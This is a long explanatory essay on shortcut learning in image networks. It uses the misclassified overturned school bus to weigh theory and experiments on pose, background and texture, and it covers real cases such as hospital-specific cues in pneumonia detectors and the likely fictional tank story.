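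In one thought experiment, a chess book marks the best moves with red arrows. A network can predict every move in the book by following the arrows, without learning chess. One view is that the harm comes from not learning chess, and that learning the arrows as well would do no harm by itself.

Results on the celebrity photographs offer some evidence that starvation affects real image networks. When Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty that discourages very confident scores, accuracy on blond men rose from 40.4% to 83.2% with the same pictures. The network could therefore learn much more about hair from them than it did with ordinary training. However, the researchers tuned the penalty separately for each hair colour, so some of the gain may have come from the tuning.

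Their other main test is less relevant to the puzzle of a core feature that predicts the label perfectly. They trained networks on coloured digits whose labels were wrong a quarter of the time, so a digit's shape could predict its label at most 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored 23.7% once the colours were mostly reversed, but colour was the better predictor in training, as snow could be when some blades were hidden.

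### Where long training leads

If starvation only delays the core feature, longer training might fix the problem. When a linear model can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss keeps increasing the weights, but their proportions approach those of the *max-margin* solution. This is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

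In the two-weight model, that solution gives the snow no weight. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) started from this puzzle in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, using the same four kinds of example. They found two ways a linear model can still rely on a spurious feature even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly.

One reason training settles on the easier cue is that it is slow to reduce a spurious feature's influence. Researchers proved that this influence, relative to the core feature's, fades only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and more slowly the stronger the correlation. To test this in neural networks, they made a dataset in which every image appeared once with a matching cue and once with a mismatched one. They then copied the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies add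 no new examples to separate, so the max-margin solution stays the same, but the networks trained with the copies relied more on the cue.

The other way involves the max-margin solution itself and arises because real core features vary from picture to picture. Suppose the snow feature is +1 for snow and −1 for bare road, while the blade's strength varies. The faintest blade scores 0.25 among the many plows in snow and 1 among the few on bare road, because a larger group contains more difficult pictures. Buses have the same values with the signs reversed. A classifier that uses only the blade needs a weight of 4 to give every picture a margin of at least 1. A blade weight of 1.6 and a snow weight of 0.6 also achieve this, with a weight vector of length about 1.7. The max-margin solution is the shortest weight vector that meets this requirement, so it uses the snow. It mislabels a plow on bare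 road whose blade scores 0.25, because 1.6 × 0.25 − 0.6 is negative.

Nagarajan and colleagues turned this into a bound. Let r be the length of the shortest core-only weight vector that handles the exceptions, divided by the length of the shortest one that handles all the examples. If the spurious feature has size 1, the max-margin solution gives it a weight w with

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6, and reversing the spurious feature lowers a margin by at least 1.2, enough to turn a margin of 1 negative. If r is close to 1, w must be close to zero. They observed that the required length grows with the number of examples in images of digits and everyday objects, but they did not prove why. Their guarantees hold for linear models under several conditions, including that the core and spurious features are independent within each class.

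Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found that the max-margin solution can rely on the shortcut more than the core feature, even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly and without variation. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, each with a core feature of ±1, a spurious feature of ±10 that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 random numbers unrelated to the label. The random numbers represent incidental details, such as the pattern of clouds in a photograph. The model reached 100% accuracy in training, but less than 40% on new examples in which the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

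The model had used the spurious feature for the typical examples and memorised the exceptions by their details. Adding an exception's details to the weights raises its margin by an amount proportional to the number of details, here 298, but shifts the margin of any other example by a random amount of around √298, or 17. Memorising the roughly 100 exceptions therefore has little effect on the other examples. The model got only about 30% of new exceptions right, because their details differ from the ones it memorised.

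Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature when exceptions make up less than a tenth of the examples, there are enough details relative to exceptions, and the shortcut is large enough. More training does not correct this reliance, because it is part of the solution that training converges to. The problem does not require an enormous network, since their model had fewer weights than training examples.

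Puli and colleagues suggest training for equal margins instead of large ones. In the two-weight model, typical pictures and exceptions have equal margins only if the spurious weight is zero. Puli and colleagues proved that in their own setting, a model with equal margins relies only on the core feature, as long as there are more examples than weights.

Shah and colleagues seem to say the opposite about margins, since their networks ignored complex cues that would have given a larger margin. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a network can have a large margin in its internal feature space but a small one in input space. Theorems about linear models don't cover this difference, because in those models the input space is the feature space.

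### A shortcut in the XOR problem

Most of these proofs don't cover how a network learns a complex feature while a simple one competes with it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) traces the whole process for a two-layer network in which both layers are trained.

Each example is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label, so the network has to learn how they combine. The third number is a shortcut that the network can simply copy, because it equals the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. Each remaining number is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The network trains with the logistic loss, using a fresh batch of examples at each step.

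Each unit in the first layer starts with small random weights on all d numbers, and an output weight determines whether its activity counts for +1 or −1. LaBonte and Muthukumar track how much of each unit's weight lies along the shortcut and how much along the XOR signal. Training then goes through the following phases:

- **Alignment.** In a very short opening phase, the shortcut weight of every unit takes the same sign as its output weight. A unit that votes for +1 now responds more when the third number is +1.
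- **Rapid growth.** The shortcut weight then grows by a roughly constant percentage at each step. The signal can grow at a similar percentage rate, but the shortcut also gets a constant extra push that is larger by a factor of about √d. The network soon predicts the third number on nearly every example.
- **Suppression.** For most of training, the shortcut keeps growing more slowly while the signal stays close to its starting size. Typical examples have large positive margins, and exceptions have negative margins of about the same size.

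The shortcut suppresses the signal by starving it of gradient. An example's contribution to learning the signal shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so typical examples soon contribute almost nothing. The exceptions still contribute strongly, but there are too few of them for the network to learn the signal. As d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on typical examples and to zero on exceptions. This happens with roughly the amount of data that would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut.

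The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, an extreme correlation in which the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the lists get longer. This assumption matters because the shortcut stops growing once the network's confidence in it matches its reliability, 1 − λ. If λ stays fixed, the network eventually reaches that point, the exceptions gain influence and the shortcut can shrink. In simulations with 100 numbers and a large enough λ, some units picked up the XOR signal after about 500 steps, and the network came to classify the exceptions correctly. It also kept the shortcut, with some units specialising in XOR and others in the third number.

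LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive a formula for how long the signal takes to overtake the shortcut in an idealised one-unit network. If the signal starts at a strength of 0.01, it gives about 18 units of training time when 5% of examples are exceptions, 59 when 1% are, and roughly 400 when 0.1% are. They have not proved that a full network behaves this way.

### Where in a network the shortcut arises

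These theories treat a network as one or two layers, but image networks have many. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, investigated which layers are responsible for learning shortcuts. They divided four kinds of image network into six blocks each and trained them separately on clean data, in which the spurious cue was uninformative, and on skewed data, in which it almost always matched the label. The cues included a handwritten digit blended faintly or strongly into the corner of a picture, the background behind a bird, and the gender of a person with blond hair. ResNet-18 misclassified 4.3% of clean test pictures after training on clean data and 25.3% after training with the strongly blended digits.

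To divide this increase among the blocks, they trained hybrid networks in which some blocks learned from clean data while the others learned from skewed data alongside them. They used two measures:

- *Spurious feature encoding* is the part of the extra error that disappears when the early blocks learn from clean data and the later blocks still learn from skewed data. It shows how far the early blocks supply a spurious cue for the later ones to use.
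- *Core feature forgetting* is the part of the extra error that remains when the early blocks learn from skewed data and the later blocks learn from clean data. It shows how far the early blocks have lost information that the later ones would need.

Shallower layers generally encoded the spurious feature and deeper layers lost the core feature, but no single block accounted for the shortcut. Where the spurious feature was encoded depended on the cue. In a small vision transformer, about 80% of the encoding of the corner digits happened in the second and third blocks. For gender, most of the encoding happened in the fifth block in all four networks, perhaps because gender is more abstract than a digit in the corner of a picture.

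With the strongest skews and the main training method, the final layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting. Training only that layer on clean data would therefore have removed most of the extra error, so the layers below still carried much of the information about the core feature. Retraining the last layer as a remedy is based on this idea.

That finding doesn't fit easily with the networks of Shah and colleagues, which were completely insensitive to the complex cue. The two studies measured different things, and a network can carry information that its final layer ignores. They also started from different networks. Tsoy and Konstantinov's main results come from networks that had been trained on ImageNet and so already had detectors for many kinds of object.

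### When the easier cue is the right one

If the blade were worth ±3 and the snow ±1 in the two-weight example, the same step would favour the blade, and starvation would protect the model from the snow. Pezeshki and colleagues argue more generally that when training and test data share the same dominant feature, ignoring weaker ones can prevent overfitting, which is learning chance patterns in the training set that don't hold elsewhere.

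Many researchers think deep learning works partly because networks tend to learn simple rules. Large networks can fit completely random labels, so their ability to fit the training data cannot explain why they do well on new data. Countless rules fit the training examples but fail on everything else, and a tendency to learn simple functions first is a leading candidate explanation for why networks avoid them. A training method without this tendency might stop relying on snow in the background of an image, but memorise other irrelevant details, such as the clouds, instead.

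The preference for easier cues can also cause harm when there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that networks can perform better on some groups than others even when the training data are balanced, because some groups are more complex for the networks to learn.

It is less clear how far the theorems apply to large pretrained models. LaBonte and Muthukumar say that extending their proof to three layers would be difficult, and that real data contain many competing signals and shortcuts. Theorems about very wide networks assume that the internal features hardly change, but much of what large models do is learn new features. Most of the proofs also assume that training starts from zero or small random weights, but a pretrained model may already have a strong blade detector when it starts learning about snowplows. That would be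 like giving the core feature a size of 3 in the two-weight example.

Pretraining on ImageNet did not prevent shortcuts in Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments. With the strongly blended digits, error rose from 1.9% to 11.6% in the most accurate of their four networks and from 7.2% to 52.4% in the least accurate. The networks were small image classifiers, though, and most of their training pictures had a cue that matched the label. The theory makes it plausible that snow was an easier cue than a blade for Inception-v3, but no theorem establishes how easy either is to detect in a photograph.

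## Controlled tests of pose, background and texture

Experiments that change one cue at a time can test what the theorems leave open. For the overturned bus, the cues to vary are its pose, the snowy road around it, and the colours and patterns on its surface.

### Thirty objects at random angles

Alcorn and colleagues varied pose using 3D computer models of 30 objects, 20 of them vehicles. They chose the most realistic from about 100 models. To check that Inception-v3 could recognise them, they rendered each object in 36 common views, upright and turned in steps of 30°. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these pictures correctly, somewhat better than its score on ImageNet photographs.

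They then rotated each object at random about all three axes, placed it at a random spot in the frame and a random distance from the camera, and rendered a million pictures under each of three kinds of lighting. For the median object, Inception-v3 labelled only 3.09% of the pictures correctly. The figure was 0.29% for the jeep, 3.48% for the school bus and 49.88% for the umbrella. All these pictures had the same plain grey background, so Inception-v3 can fail to recognise a school bus even when there is no snow in the picture.

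Many of the random poses put the object far from the camera, where Inception-v3 seldom got it right, so 3.09% is not its accuracy on overturned vehicles. Alcorn and colleagues also say that naming an object from an arbitrary pose is an ill-posed task, and they didn't measure how many of the pictures people could name. Still, position and distance probably don't explain most of the failures. When the same random procedure was applied to three soccer balls, which look much the same however they are rotated, Inception-v3 misclassified only 4% or 5% of the pictures.

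In another test, the researchers took 100 poses of each object that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, and gave one rotation angle 100 new random values while holding everything else fixed. New values for pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) caused an error 83% of the time, for roll (tipping sideways) 81%, and for yaw (turning left or right) 69%. The smallest rotations that caused an error were typically 8.02° of pitch, 9.17° of roll and 10.31° of yaw.

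Each of those small angles is a median, across poses and objects, of the smallest change, among 100 random ones, that caused a misclassification. The starting poses were any that Inception-v3 classified correctly, and some may already have been close to failure. So the figures don't imply that an upright bus becomes unrecognisable once it leans by nine degrees.

Inception-v3 was not the only network to fail. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 pictures that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a score of at least 0.9, and showed them to two other networks trained on ImageNet. AlexNet misclassified a median of 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%. AlexNet's result is weaker evidence of a shared weakness than it seems, because the network also misclassified 99.67% of random poses not selected for difficulty, which left almost no room for a higher error rate on the selected ones.

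A more informative comparison is with YOLOv3, which finds and labels objects in a scene and was trained on different photographs. It failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, but correctly labelled 81.03% of a sample that Inception-v3 had got right. For the school bus, YOLOv3 was right on 18 of 30 poses that Inception-v3 had recognised and on only 4 of the 1,350 that Inception-v3 had misclassified.

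### Adding the missing pictures

If the training data lack odd poses, adding them should help. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on ImageNet plus 1,300 misclassified renderings of each of their 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of the same objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven new objects from the same categories, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

AlexNet apparently learned something much narrower than how a bus looks on its side, which should have helped it recognise other buses in that position. The training set may have encouraged this, because it gave each object's odd renderings a separate label. Alcorn and colleagues point out that the network could have used the grey background to tell the renderings from ordinary photographs, and then needed only some colour or detail to distinguish 30 objects. They suspect that using many more 3D models would give better results,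 but no large collection of sufficient quality existed.

A much simpler experiment avoids the problem of the grey background. In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, all the same blue, on random checkerboards and rotated by at most 72° either way. They left out nines, since an upside-down nine looks like a six. Accuracy was highest within the trained range and fell sharply as the digits were rotated further beyond it. Similar networks with an added component for undoing rotations, trained on the same limited range, kept nearly the same accuracy at all angles. The training pictures therefore contained enough information about rotation to cover the unseen angles, but the ordinary network did not extract it. The digits are a toy case, and Dinh and Deny say that nobody has yet shown such methods working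 out-of-distribution on large, complex datasets.

Training on large photograph collections helps networks recognize objects in unusual poses, even when the pictures weren't chosen for their odd poses. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks on renderings of 17 objects, including a fire engine, a forklift and a tractor. They rotated each object about one axis at a time, keeping its size and position fixed. Accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points lower than on upright views, with an average drop of 29.5 points. Every network did worst when the object was turned by 90°, roughly as when a bus falls on its side.

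The best network, a version of EfficientNet, trained on 300 million pictures. Networks that trained only on ImageNet's roughly one million were among the worst. But a smaller version of EfficientNet that trained on the same 300 million did no better than many networks with less data, and another family of networks trained on 3.6 billion and still didn't beat the best one. Whether a network learned from labels, captions or unlabelled pictures made little difference. The best network also trained on pictures that a program had rotated and slanted, which may explain why it did well when the whole image was rotated. It did less well when an object turned to show a different side.

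Abbas and Deny predicted a network's accuracy under combined changes by multiplying its accuracies under each change alone, and this rule matched most of the networks well. For example, a network that is right on 80% of rotated objects and 70% of shrunken objects should be right on 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of objects that are both. Combining rotation about all three axes with shrinking cut accuracy by 24.5 to 78.2 percentage points, which helps to explain why Alcorn and colleagues, who varied everything at once, found such low accuracy.

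Accuracy fell less on photographs. Abbas and Deny tested networks on a collection that people had made by walking around household and street objects with a camera. Average accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on a comparable set of ordinary photographs, and four networks did nearly as well on both. Somebody who walks around a bench sees its back, but hardly ever its underside. Controlled renderings can show poses that photographs rarely contain, but because those poses are rare, the results can't be used to estimate how often a network would fail in use.

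### What people see in 40 milliseconds

These results show a deficit relative to people only if people can recognise the same pictures. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed 147 renderings of 51 objects to 24 people, five vision networks and seven models that take both images and text. The renderings had no background to help or mislead the viewers. Each person or model had to choose between the correct name and one wrong name, so guessing would be right half the time.

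Each person took the test twice. The first time, half the people saw the picture for 150 milliseconds and the other half for 40. A flickering checkerboard then replaced it, which interrupts the brain's processing of the picture. The second time, everyone could look as long as they liked, and took about two seconds on average.

| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
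| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

With unlimited time, people were as accurate on rotated objects as on upright ones. At 40 milliseconds, their accuracy fell to about that of the vision networks. Assuming viewers guess when they don't recognise an object, a score of 98.9% means they recognised about 98% of the rotated objects, and a score of 69.8% means they recognised about 40%.

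Extra time evidently lets people process an unusual picture further. Ollikka and colleagues consider several possible explanations, such as gathering more evidence from a noisy signal or sending information back from later visual areas of the brain to earlier ones. The five networks process every picture in one pass of fixed length, so they could not use extra time. In earlier experiments, the psychologist Pierre Jolicoeur found that people take longer to name a drawing the further it is turned from upright.

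Vision networks make different mistakes from people who see a picture only briefly. Ollikka and colleagues used a measure called *error consistency*, which is how much two viewers agree beyond chance about which pictures they get right. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of pictures by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they actually match on 79%, which is halfway from 58% to 100%, their error consistency is 0.5. The networks were more consistent with one another than with people who had 40 milliseconds to view each picture. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* reports that people's errors did not become more like those of ten networks when viewing times got shorter.

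Some of the mistakes suggest how people and the networks might differ. Every network called an overturned stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, while most people recognized it even when they saw it for only 40 milliseconds. People who saw a jellyfish only briefly confused it with a lampshade, which has a similar outline, but the networks did not. Ollikka and colleagues think that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on details. They base this on inspecting the errors, and say that confirming it would require changing an object's texture independently of its structure.

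The selection of pictures also put the networks at a disadvantage. EfficientNet had misclassified nearly half of the rotated pictures, and the incorrect answer option was often the label it had mistakenly given. The five vision networks, which did not include EfficientNet, averaged 54.2% on these pictures and 80.0% on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had classified correctly. The 80.0% figure is the fairer comparison, and it is still well below people's accuracy with unlimited time.

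### Naming an object and knowing how far it has turned

Gemini's score of 97.7% counts against any claim that neural networks can't recognise objects in odd poses. Gemini is a large *multimodal model*, which takes both images and text, and Google released the version tested in 2024. Ollikka and colleagues couldn't tell why it did so well. It could compare the picture with both suggested names before answering, as people could. It may also have trained on far more pictures of rotated objects, or on the 3D models used in the test, which were available online.

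A model can recognise an object without being good at judging its orientation. In *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), the University of Auckland reports that commercial versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing unfamiliar shapes or the lengths of lines. *RotBench* (2025) tested how well multimodal models could identify a photograph's rotation. The leading commercial models identified upright photographs as upright almost perfectly and usually identified upside-down ones correctly, but all had difficulty with quarter turns.

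*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) went further and tested 12 models on rotation. They could tell whether an object had rotated between two views 87.8% of the time. When they had to compare the rotation with 90°, their accuracy was 37.9%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 93.3% for people. On a question about the approximate range of the angle, they averaged 40.5% and people 88.9%. The researchers then trained a simple linear readout on the models' internal activity, and it did substantially better on the second question than the models' own answers, which shows that the models had encoded some of the information without using it.

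A model might correctly name an overturned bus and still encode little information about how far it has rolled. The correct name alone wouldn't be good evidence of structural knowledge, because a model trained on enough images of overturned vehicles could learn the name for each view separately.

Alcorn and colleagues thought that depth information might help networks recognise objects from unusual angles, but the results of two later studies are mixed. In *Evaluating 2D and 3D-Aware Vision Foundation Models for Vehicle Attribute Recognition* (2026), viewing angle affected how well DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, recognised types of vehicle. It had no statistically significant effect on Depth Anything v2, a network for estimating depth, although that doesn't prove there was none. Depth Anything v2 also misclassified 33% of minibuses as buses, possibly because both are box-shaped,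 and was much worse at identifying makes and models. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, adding 3D information to the pictures made five networks more accurate, but the gain was larger for usual viewpoints than for unusual ones. Depth cues in a picture seem to improve recognition in general without removing the disadvantage of unusual angles.

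### Changing what is behind the object

Abbas and Deny also tested the effect of background. They placed each object on plain grey and on two photographs of its usual surroundings. They then compared rotating only the object within the image plane, while the background stayed upright, with rotating the whole picture.

Most of the weaker networks recognized rotated objects better when the background stayed upright, and they lost accuracy when only the background turned, so they were evidently getting some help from it. The best networks did better when the background turned with the object, and they were the only ones whose accuracy rose when grey replaced the background. Abbas and Deny think the mismatch between an upright background and a rotated object hurt the best networks.

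A bus on its side on a level road has this mismatch. The result also means that we can't assume a background has the same effect on tipped-over objects as on upright ones. These were suitable backgrounds, which ought to help. Snow behind a school bus is less usual and makes other answers more likely.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted each one onto two new backgrounds. One came from the same category, such as another dog photograph for a dog, and the other came from a random category. Both versions have the unnatural edges and lighting of a cut-out, so the difference in accuracy between them is due mainly to the information in the background. Networks did worse with random backgrounds, and they could often label a picture from the background alone. More accurate networks tended to depend less on backgrounds.

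When each object was placed on the most harmful background available, the error rate reached about 88%, even though the network could classify the object itself correctly. Like the eight-degree rotation, this is the worst case among many, so it measures how vulnerable a network is rather than how often it fails. The test also grouped ImageNet into nine broad categories, so a network that changed its answer from "school bus" to "snowplow" would still have counted as correct, because both are wheeled vehicles.

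In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) built a correlation between bird type and background into a dataset called *Waterbirds*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water or land. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A network trained in the ordinary way classified about 97% of test pictures correctly when groups were weighted by their share of the training data, but only about 60% of waterbirds over land, the group it classified least accurately.

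Average accuracy hides the problem because only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 1.2%, showed waterbirds over land. Getting 40% of such pictures wrong lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

*Waterbirds* is good evidence that ordinary training can make a network depend on a background, because the researchers created the correlation, chose its strength, and knew which groups of images would reverse it. But because the correlation was artificial, we can't infer from it how strongly snow and snowplows are correlated in ImageNet, or how much Inception-v3 relied on that correlation.

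Some indirect evidence suggests that rare categories are most at risk. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a network trained on equal numbers of pictures per category with one trained on a collection in which some categories were rare. It used maps that mark the parts of a picture that contribute most to a label. The two networks' maps agreed closely for common categories and much less for rare ones. In one example, the evidence for "speedboat" lay largely in the sea. A few pictures of a rare object are likely to share the same kind of scenery, which makes the scenery look like a more reliable cue than it is. The maps show where the evidence came from, but checking how much the label depended on it would require a background swap.

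Placing an object in the wrong scene can also disrupt how a network detects other objects in that scene. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a picture of a living room and moved it around. Object-detection programs sometimes missed or mislabelled the elephant, depending on its position. They also sometimes stopped detecting other objects in the room or changed their labels, even when the elephant didn't touch them.

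This demonstration is dramatic but less controlled than a background swap, because sliding the elephant changes its position, what it covers and what it stands next to all at once. The pasted edge is also unlike anything in an ordinary photograph. The experiment does show that context can affect labels in both directions, so the surroundings may change the label of an odd object and the object may change theirs.

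### The dispute over texture

The network may have relied on the bus rather than the road, but on the wrong properties of the bus. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. A convolutional neural network (CNN), such as Inception-v3, detects the same small patterns all over a picture and combines them in later layers.

One experiment tested whether people and networks recognize objects by shape or texture, using a program that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. In the best-known image, a cat keeps its outline but has the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. The researchers counted "cat" as a choice of shape and "elephant" as a choice of texture. Among answers that matched one or the other, about 96% of people's answers and 22% of ResNet-50's matched the shape. When the researchers trained the same kind of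 network on repainted pictures, in which texture no longer predicted the label, it mostly chose the shape. The preference for texture therefore came at least partly from the training data.

For several years this was the standard account of what such networks rely on. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues challenged it in 2025 in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They objected to judging a network by which of two conflicting cues it follows, so they weakened shape, texture or colour in turn and measured how much accuracy fell each time. In these tests, CNNs depended mostly on *local shape*, meaning the outlines of small parts rather than the arrangement of the whole object. Newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence.

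Conflict tests and suppression tests can give different answers about the same network. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each category, with 3 points for an animal's texture and 2 for its shape, and 1 point is enough to decide the category when the cues don't conflict. For a cat in elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network always chooses the texture and appears completely biased towards it in the conflict test. For an ordinary cat, "cat" still gets 2 points when the texture is removed and 3 when the shape is removed. The network is right both times, so in the suppression test it appears able to do without either cue.

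Both results would be correct, because a conflict test shows which cue the network follows when two cues conflict, while a suppression test shows which cue it needs. The conflict test seems more relevant to a school bus in a snowy street, since the picture contains real evidence for two answers. The suppression test is probably better for finding out what a network has learned about buses in general.

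Each kind of picture also has its own distortions. Repainting can blur or bend the outline it should preserve, and a cat with elephant skin looks unlike almost anything in ImageNet. Suppressing one cue usually changes other features of the picture. Cutting up a picture to destroy the overall shape creates new edges, and smoothing away texture can remove small parts. A network may fail because it relied on the missing cue, or because the altered picture no longer resembles its training data.

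### Which explanations of the bus error survive

The experiments suggest that Inception-v3 did not recognise school buses by colour and texture alone. A bus tipped over usually still shows plenty of yellow, even if the camera sees more of its roof or underside, so a network that relied only on colour and texture should have kept much of its confidence. Reliance on local shape explains the failures better. When a bus rolls onto its side, a row of windows becomes a column and the wheel arches face another way, so detectors for the usual outlines may no longer respond.

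Pose can therefore explain why the score for "school bus" collapsed, but it explains less well why "snowplow" replaced it, because a bad pose makes some wrong label likely without favouring "snowplow". In the random poses, the typical object received 240 different wrong labels with a score above 0.7, and the 30 objects together received 990 of the 1,000 labels, counting labels at any score.

If Inception-v3 called an overturned bus a snowplow 5% of the time on a grey background and 50% of the time on snow, then out of 100 buses on snow, 50 would get that label, and the snow would have made the difference for at least 45 of them. Nobody has published the real percentages, and the network may be more likely to call any large yellow vehicle a snowplow, whatever the background. Still, the "snowplow" label on a picture containing snow is some evidence that the snow affected the answer, and background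 tests strengthen it by showing that networks of this kind use scenery.

It remains unclear whether the network had seen too few pictures or hadn't learned how a bus is put together. More data clearly helps, since the networks trained on hundreds of millions of photographs did better. But the retrained AlexNet failed on new objects, and the digit network failed on unfamiliar angles, which suggests that examples of some poses don't automatically teach a network about rotation. A network without a general way to handle rotation needs examples of many more poses, and ImageNet is unlikely to contain enough of them.

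The dispute about the snow would be easy to settle. The program that Alcorn and colleagues released can render their school bus against a photograph, so someone could put the bus on a snowy road, roll it over one degree at a time and record the angle at which "snowplow" first scores higher than "school bus".

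## Failures in hospitals, wildlife surveys and driving

A researcher with a rendering program can change one detail of an image at a time, such as the angle of a bus, but someone investigating a real error often has only a record of what the system did. To blame the error on a shortcut, the investigator needs evidence that the system relied on a particular cue and would have been right otherwise. Lower accuracy at a new hospital or on a new road isn't enough to show either. The most famous real-world case probably never happened. The best evidence comes from medicine, and there is much less for driving.

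### The network that learned the weather

In the usual version of the story, the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did perfectly on pictures held back for testing, but no better than chance on a new batch from the Pentagon. Someone then noticed that the photographers had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the pictures of empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

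The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects printed versions of the tank story going back to 1992 and finds that they differ in almost every detail. The sun shines on the tanks in some versions and on the empty forest in others. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and sometimes the network relies on the length of the shadows or how the film was developed. No version leads back to a report of the experiment. Citations tend to end with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article but left out the word in a book published the same year.

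The essay traces the story to a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, Fredkin recalled a talk, about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks. He had suggested at the talk that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he didn't claim that anyone had confirmed this. One conjecture is that the talk was about a project on aerial photographs by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall. Kanal later wrote that their method worked so well that the Army classified the final reports. A 1962 report on the preliminary work describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness, which would have made it difficult for the method to learn brightness instead of tanks.

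A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the pictures, is true but often misreported. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained the network badly in 2016 to test whether people would notice the fault once a program showed them which parts of a picture the network relied on.

The essay also argues that biased data seldom make a deployed network useless, because if they often did, critics could cite real cases instead of a fictional one. It cites Torralba and Efros, whose car classifier fell from 57% accuracy on ImageNet to 36% on another collection, a large drop but not a total failure. The argument is reasonable for total failures, which people tend to notice. But shortcuts are harder to spot in systems that still work fairly well, and the hospital studies found them in such systems.

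### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two datasets, one with 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and one with 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept 3,807 images from Indiana for testing only. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

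They measured accuracy by the *AUC*, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random picture with pneumonia than to a random picture without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training pictures | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both together | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
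| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the mixed test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each hospital's pictures separately. On the mixed set, the network could raise its score by recognizing which hospital a picture came from, because Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pictures with pneumonia but only 20% of those without it. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai picture above every NIH picture, without looking at the lungs, has an AUC of 0.861 on the mixed set but is no better than chance within a single hospital.

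A separate network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right on more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but most regions of a typical NIH image were enough to identify the source without it. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department with no errors. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). A detector trained only on one hospital's patients could therefore still learn this kind of shortcut.

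But the fact that a network can identify the hospital doesn't prove that the pneumonia detector relied on it. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes between encoding a cue and relying on it, and describes an experiment in which a researcher removed most of the information about the hospital from the features of a model for tissue images. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The model could evidently identify disease almost as well without the hospital cue.

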